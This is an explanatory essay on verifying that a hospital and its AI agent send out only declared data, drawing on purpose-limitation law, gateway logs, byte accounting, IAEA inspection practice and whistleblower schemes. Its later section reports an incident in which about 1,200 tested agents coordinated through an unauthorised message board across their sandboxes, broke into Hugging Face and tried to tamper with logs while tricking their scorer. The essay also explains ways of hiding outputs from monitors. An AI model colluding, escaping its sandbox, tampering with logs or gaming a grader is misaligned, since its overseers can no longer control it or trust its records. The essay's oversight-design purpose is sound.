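Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* aims to close this gap. It describes a hypothetical clinic that collects voice recordings from psychiatric patients who have agreed to take part in research. The clinic anonymises the recordings and trains a model that detects depression from speech. It could sell the model to an insurer, which might use it on people who phone for a quote, or it could pass on the anonymised recordings for the insurer to train its own model. European data-protection law would do little to prevent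 either transfer. It would apply once the insurer assessed a particular applicant, but applicants often have to consent if they want insurance.

Under the proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model on a data set would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data was anonymous. Developers of models with a high risk of harmful reuse would also have to register with a supervisory authority.

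The duty to prove where data came from is the easier part of the rule to enforce. If the sepsis table arrived with a signed declaration of "research", University X could present the declaration, and so could a company that later received the table. A company without such a record would be in breach whatever it intended. It is much harder to establish whether a model's use follows the original purpose, because a depression score can serve a clinic or an insurer and the owner can run the model in private. The rule might also block reuse that most patients would welcome, such as adapting the model to detect early dementia. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the rule would promote research overall by protecting its results from abuse.

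### True and uninformative

Some declared purposes are so broad that they are true of almost any use. "Service improvement" covers fixing an error, training a new model, studying which customers are likely to leave, and setting prices. Tschantz and colleagues quote a bank's policy that lets employees use customer information "for business purposes only", which would exclude little beyond private curiosity. In their audit, a vague purpose makes $B_p$ so large that practically every log fits it.

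Without reading the content, a reviewer can ask the hospital which use of the data would violate its declared purpose. If the hospital can't name one, the purpose is too broad to verify.

French guidance on AI development shows how to state a purpose more specifically. When a developer doesn't yet know how people will use a system, CNIL's *Define the purpose of the processing in the development phase* requires the stated purpose to include the type of system and its technical capabilities. It recommends adding the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions the design excludes and, as far as possible, the conditions of use. For scientific research, CNIL may accept less detail, since researchers often can't define all their objectives at the start.

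Instead of "research", the hospital could declare "comparison of two antibiotics under protocol 114, until December 2027; no linking to other data about individuals, no use for insurance or marketing". The exclusions are the most useful part for a reviewer, because prohibitions are easier to audit. Some of this declaration still depends on what University X intends, but if its log records that someone linked the table to an insurer's customer list, the declaration is false whatever the reason.

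## How can a reviewer detect outputs that were never declared?

A reviewer can look for undeclared outputs by measuring what leaves the hospital and comparing it with what the hospital declared. This works for large outputs on known routes. Small outputs are much harder to find because a table of patients can be smaller than the measurement error. Measurement also misses outputs of any size sent by a route that has no meter. To find these outputs, the reviewer depends mostly on staff who know about them and recipients who report what they received.

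### Correct and complete

Mathematical proofs, enclaves and random audits all start from a declaration, so they can't reveal an output that the hospital never declared.

In the auditor in a box design, a positive commitment is proof that a claimed activity is taking place, and a negative commitment is proof that nothing else is going on. The enclave provides only positive commitments by default, so an AI company could run acceptable queries through it and forbidden ones on another machine.

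Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem further. Their working paper asks how one state could check that another is following agreed rules on AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips for months. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. They arrived at four subgoals, which also fit the hospital:

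| Subgoal | In an agreement on AI | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | the declared computing took place as claimed | the declared file is the one that left |
| 1.B | the declared models, data and code have the required properties | the table has k = 10 |
| 2.A | known data centres did no large undeclared work | nothing undeclared left through a known exit |
| 2.B | there are no hidden data centres | there is no unknown exit |

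A rational cheat will choose the subgoal where the risk of discovery is lowest, so the whole scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part:

$$P(\text{detection}) \approx \min(P_{1A},\ P_{1B},\ P_{2A},\ P_{2B})$$

If an enclave catches 95% of false declarations but the reviewer finds only 1% of undeclared outputs, a dishonest hospital will stop declaring its tables falsely and send them undeclared. Deterring an undeclared output that brings in €5,000 would then take a penalty of more than €500,000, even if the enclave were improved.

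### One exit

The hospital can start by setting its firewall so that the agent's computers can send data only to a gateway run by the reviewer or a neutral provider. The gateway holds each file inside the hospital until it receives a signed declaration containing the file's hash, and then forwards the file.

Data also leaves the hospital in forms other than files. If the agent looks up a drug on a website, the search terms leave, and if its model runs on an outside provider's servers, so does every prompt. Nobody will write a declaration for each of these, so the hospital and the reviewer have to agree on some routine traffic that may leave without one. An undeclared output could leave under any of these exemptions, so the gateway should restrict each one to named addresses and limit how much data can be sent.

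Other routes avoid the gateway, such as a memory stick, a printer, or a doctor's phone with a private account at an AI company. Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly through visits during construction, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms or piping. A network engineer could similarly inspect the hospital's cables and firewall rules for hidden connections.

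The auditor-in-a-box proposal would give an outside evaluator access to an AI company's data and part of its code. The evaluator would set up automatic checks and return periodically to confirm that they are still connected to the systems in use. The proposal classes this as a negative commitment, which seems generous because someone with wide access has a good chance of finding an undeclared output channel but may still miss it, and the hospital could open a new one the day after the visit.

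### Numbered entries

The gateway can give each output the next serial number and record its declaration, commitment and file size in an append-only log, from which no one can remove an entry unnoticed. One way to build such a log is with a running hash, which remote attestation also uses to record the software a machine has loaded. If someone deletes entry 5,204, the final hash no longer matches the value the reviewer has stored.

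The hospital could still cut off the end of the log before handing it over, since no later hash depends on the last entries. A separate counter would reveal this. Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips issue a signed certificate for each job and keep a count of these certificates that can only go up. The chip would sign the count together with a fresh random number from the inspector, as in remote attestation. If the hospital's gateway did the same and reported 10,000 outputs, a log with 9,998 entries would be missing two.

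They also describe chips that lose some of their functions unless they regularly receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived. Similarly, the gateway could forward an output only after the reviewer has confirmed the log entry. If the reviewer's server failed, urgent letters would be delayed, so a hospital would need an emergency exception. The reviewer would then need to monitor how often staff used it.

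The numbering covers only outputs that pass through the gateway. A table taken out on a memory stick never gets a number, so the sequence shows no gap.

### Accounting for 3 GB

To look for traffic that isn't in the log, the reviewer can attach a meter to the hospital's outside connection. The meter counts bytes and doesn't need to decrypt them. Suppose that the 10,000 declared outputs total 40 GB in one month but the meter reads 43 GB. The unexplained remainder is

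$$R = B - \sum_i s_i - O$$

where $B$ is the meter reading, $s_i$ the declared size of output $i$, and $O$ the traffic with an innocent explanation. In this invented example, the reviewer can explain most of the 3 GB:

| Explanation | Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail encoding | 4.5 GB of the files were e-mail attachments, and e-mail converts every three bytes of these into four | 1,500 MB |
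| Packet headers | the network adds 40 bytes of addresses and other details to every 1,460 bytes of data | 1,140 MB |
| Failed deliveries | the gateway sent 60 files of 4 MB each a second time | 240 MB |
| None | | 120 MB |

A sepsis table with 5,000 patients and 100 bytes per row takes up half a megabyte, so the remaining 120 MB could hold 240 such tables, even though it is only 0.3% of the traffic.

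The 120 MB may well have an innocent explanation. For example, if the packets carried an average of 1,400 bytes of data instead of 1,460, the headers would account for another 49 MB. A remainder of zero would also prove little. If the reviewer's estimate of the innocent traffic could be off by 120 MB, the hospital might have sent 240 undeclared tables in a month with no remainder. To detect a single table, the reviewer would have to account for the traffic to within about one part in 86,000.

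The hospital can also deliberately make room for undeclared outputs by overstating file sizes. If it declares 5 MB for a 4 MB file, it can send another megabyte without affecting the total. Baker and colleagues describe the equivalent for computing, where a state claims to have run a job more often than it did and uses the spare capacity for something else. The gateway can prevent this by comparing the exact size and hash of each file with its declaration. It can also count the headers instead of estimating them. That leaves mostly exempt traffic, such as prompts to the model provider, and the reviewer can examine each route separately.

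Exact accounting still misses data hidden inside declared outputs. Fifty extra bytes in each of the 10,000 outputs could carry the whole sepsis table out in a month. Only a check of the payloads, such as a program that enforces a strict format, has a chance of finding the hidden data.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector with ambiguous findings first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious area more closely, then use more intrusive methods than usual, and in extreme cases demand a pause while the investigation continues. The hospital's reviewer could ask about the 120 MB and, if the answer is unconvincing, meter each computer separately for a week to find the source of the extra traffic. Agreeing in advance on how large a remainder triggers each step would help prevent the hospital from dismissing the questions as harassment.

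A margin of error matters less in the agreements that Baker and colleagues discuss. They want to detect projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, and they accept that smaller ones could go undetected within a power meter's margin of error. Error matters more for the hospital, because a single small table may be the most harmful output of the month.

### How nuclear inspectors search

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI computing, takes the IAEA as its model. At declared sites, the agency's inspectors examine equipment, install cameras and keep accounts of nuclear material from production to use. To find undeclared activity, the agency uses satellite images, published information and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared material. The proposal credits this system with uncovering undeclared enrichment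 facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

Baker and colleagues point out that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Even one of the most developed inspection systems in the world therefore relies partly on outside tips to find undeclared activity.

The hospital's reviewer is also worse off because an inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but not that someone has copied the sepsis table. There is no equivalent of an environmental sample to show that a copy has passed through.

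The reviewer could instead track something that every undeclared output requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that secret data centres appear difficult to detect and recommends tracking the AI chips instead. In the hospital, the equivalent is tracking access to patient records. If an account exported 5,000 rows on 12 March and no declaration covers them, the reviewer can ask what happened to them without knowing how they might have left the hospital. There may be a good explanation, such as an analysis that never left the building. The access log needs the same protection against deletion as the gateway's log.

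### Which methods exist

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers, each meant to cover all four subgoals. They based the assessment on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | chips sign records of their own work | some exist, but they are probably not secure enough against a state |
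| Network taps | devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | suitable devices and methods of analysis need development |
| Physical sensors | meters record power use and similar signs of activity | the methods for inferring the amount of computing are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations | could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
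| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | states spy on each other | in use, effectiveness unclear |

They don't estimate how many years the technical layers would take, but they say most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They also mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special hardware and installing it there.

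The hospital doesn't need to wait for this hardware, because an ordinary gateway can log a month of its traffic in full. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap between AI servers would have to handle around 100 GB a second, so it could store only samples. The hospital's 43 GB would pass in less than half a second at that rate. The hospital's difficulty is finding the other routes by which outputs could leave, and personnel-based methods are as useful for this as they are for verification between states.

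### Agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is based on six days that three outside investigators spent at OpenAI. METR found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the others, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

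Each of those messages was an output that left its sandbox undeclared, though the operator may not have meant to hide anything. If a reviewer asked such an operator for a complete list of outputs, the operator could answer honestly and still leave out 70,000 of them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the software that scored the test. This is a strong reason to keep the gateway's log on a computer that the agent can't write to, and to send the running hash to the reviewer immediately. The incident is weak evidence of how often agents create such channels in ordinary work, because it happened in a test of hacking skills. An agent that writes letters to family doctors has fewer opportunities and less reason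 to look for a way out of its sandbox.

### Staff who report

A whistleblower can reveal an output that left by a route nobody was watching. The chance of this depends on how many people know. If each of them would report it with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If each person who knows about an undeclared output has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 64% for 20 people but only 14% for three. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a doctor who sends a table to a sponsor from a private phone may be the only person who knows about it.

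Their design for a whistleblower programme is meant to raise the 5%. Employees regularly visit an office that the inspector controls, and all visits last the same time, so a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informer. During the visit, employees can read the declarations about their own work on a screen that the inspector can't see, and then say whether anything is wrong or missing. This could work in the hospital almost unchanged. A research nurse who had prepared three exports and found only two on the list could report the third without describing any patient.

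Rewards may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the report independently.

Automation could weaken this source of evidence, because fewer employees know what went out when an agent sends 10,000 outputs a month. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. The operator could remove this behaviour, though the people who removed it would know about the violation. An agent may also fail to report an output because it doesn't recognise that the output needed a declaration.

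### Recipients who report

Recipients can report deliveries without revealing the content. University X could send the reviewer a monthly list with the hash and date of every file it received from the hospital. The reviewer compares this list with the declarations, and any file that appears only on the university's list is an undeclared output. This takes little work, and it also covers files that arrived by memory stick or from a private account, provided the university records them.

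A recipient who wanted the undeclared table will leave it off the list, so the comparison mainly finds mistakes and outputs that the recipient didn't ask for. To find some of the deliberately hidden outputs, the hospital could let the reviewer add a few fictitious patients to its records, each with a working e-mail address that appears nowhere else. If an insurer writes to one of them and no declaration mentions an insurer, the data has left by an undeclared route. The reviewer doesn't have to open a table, but the method works only if the undeclared table includes contact details and someone uses them.

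An outside party, Hugging Face, was also the first to make the July attack public, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had a strong reason to look, since someone had broken into its systems. A university that receives an extra table may not notice, so the reviewer should ask for the list every month instead of waiting for a complaint.
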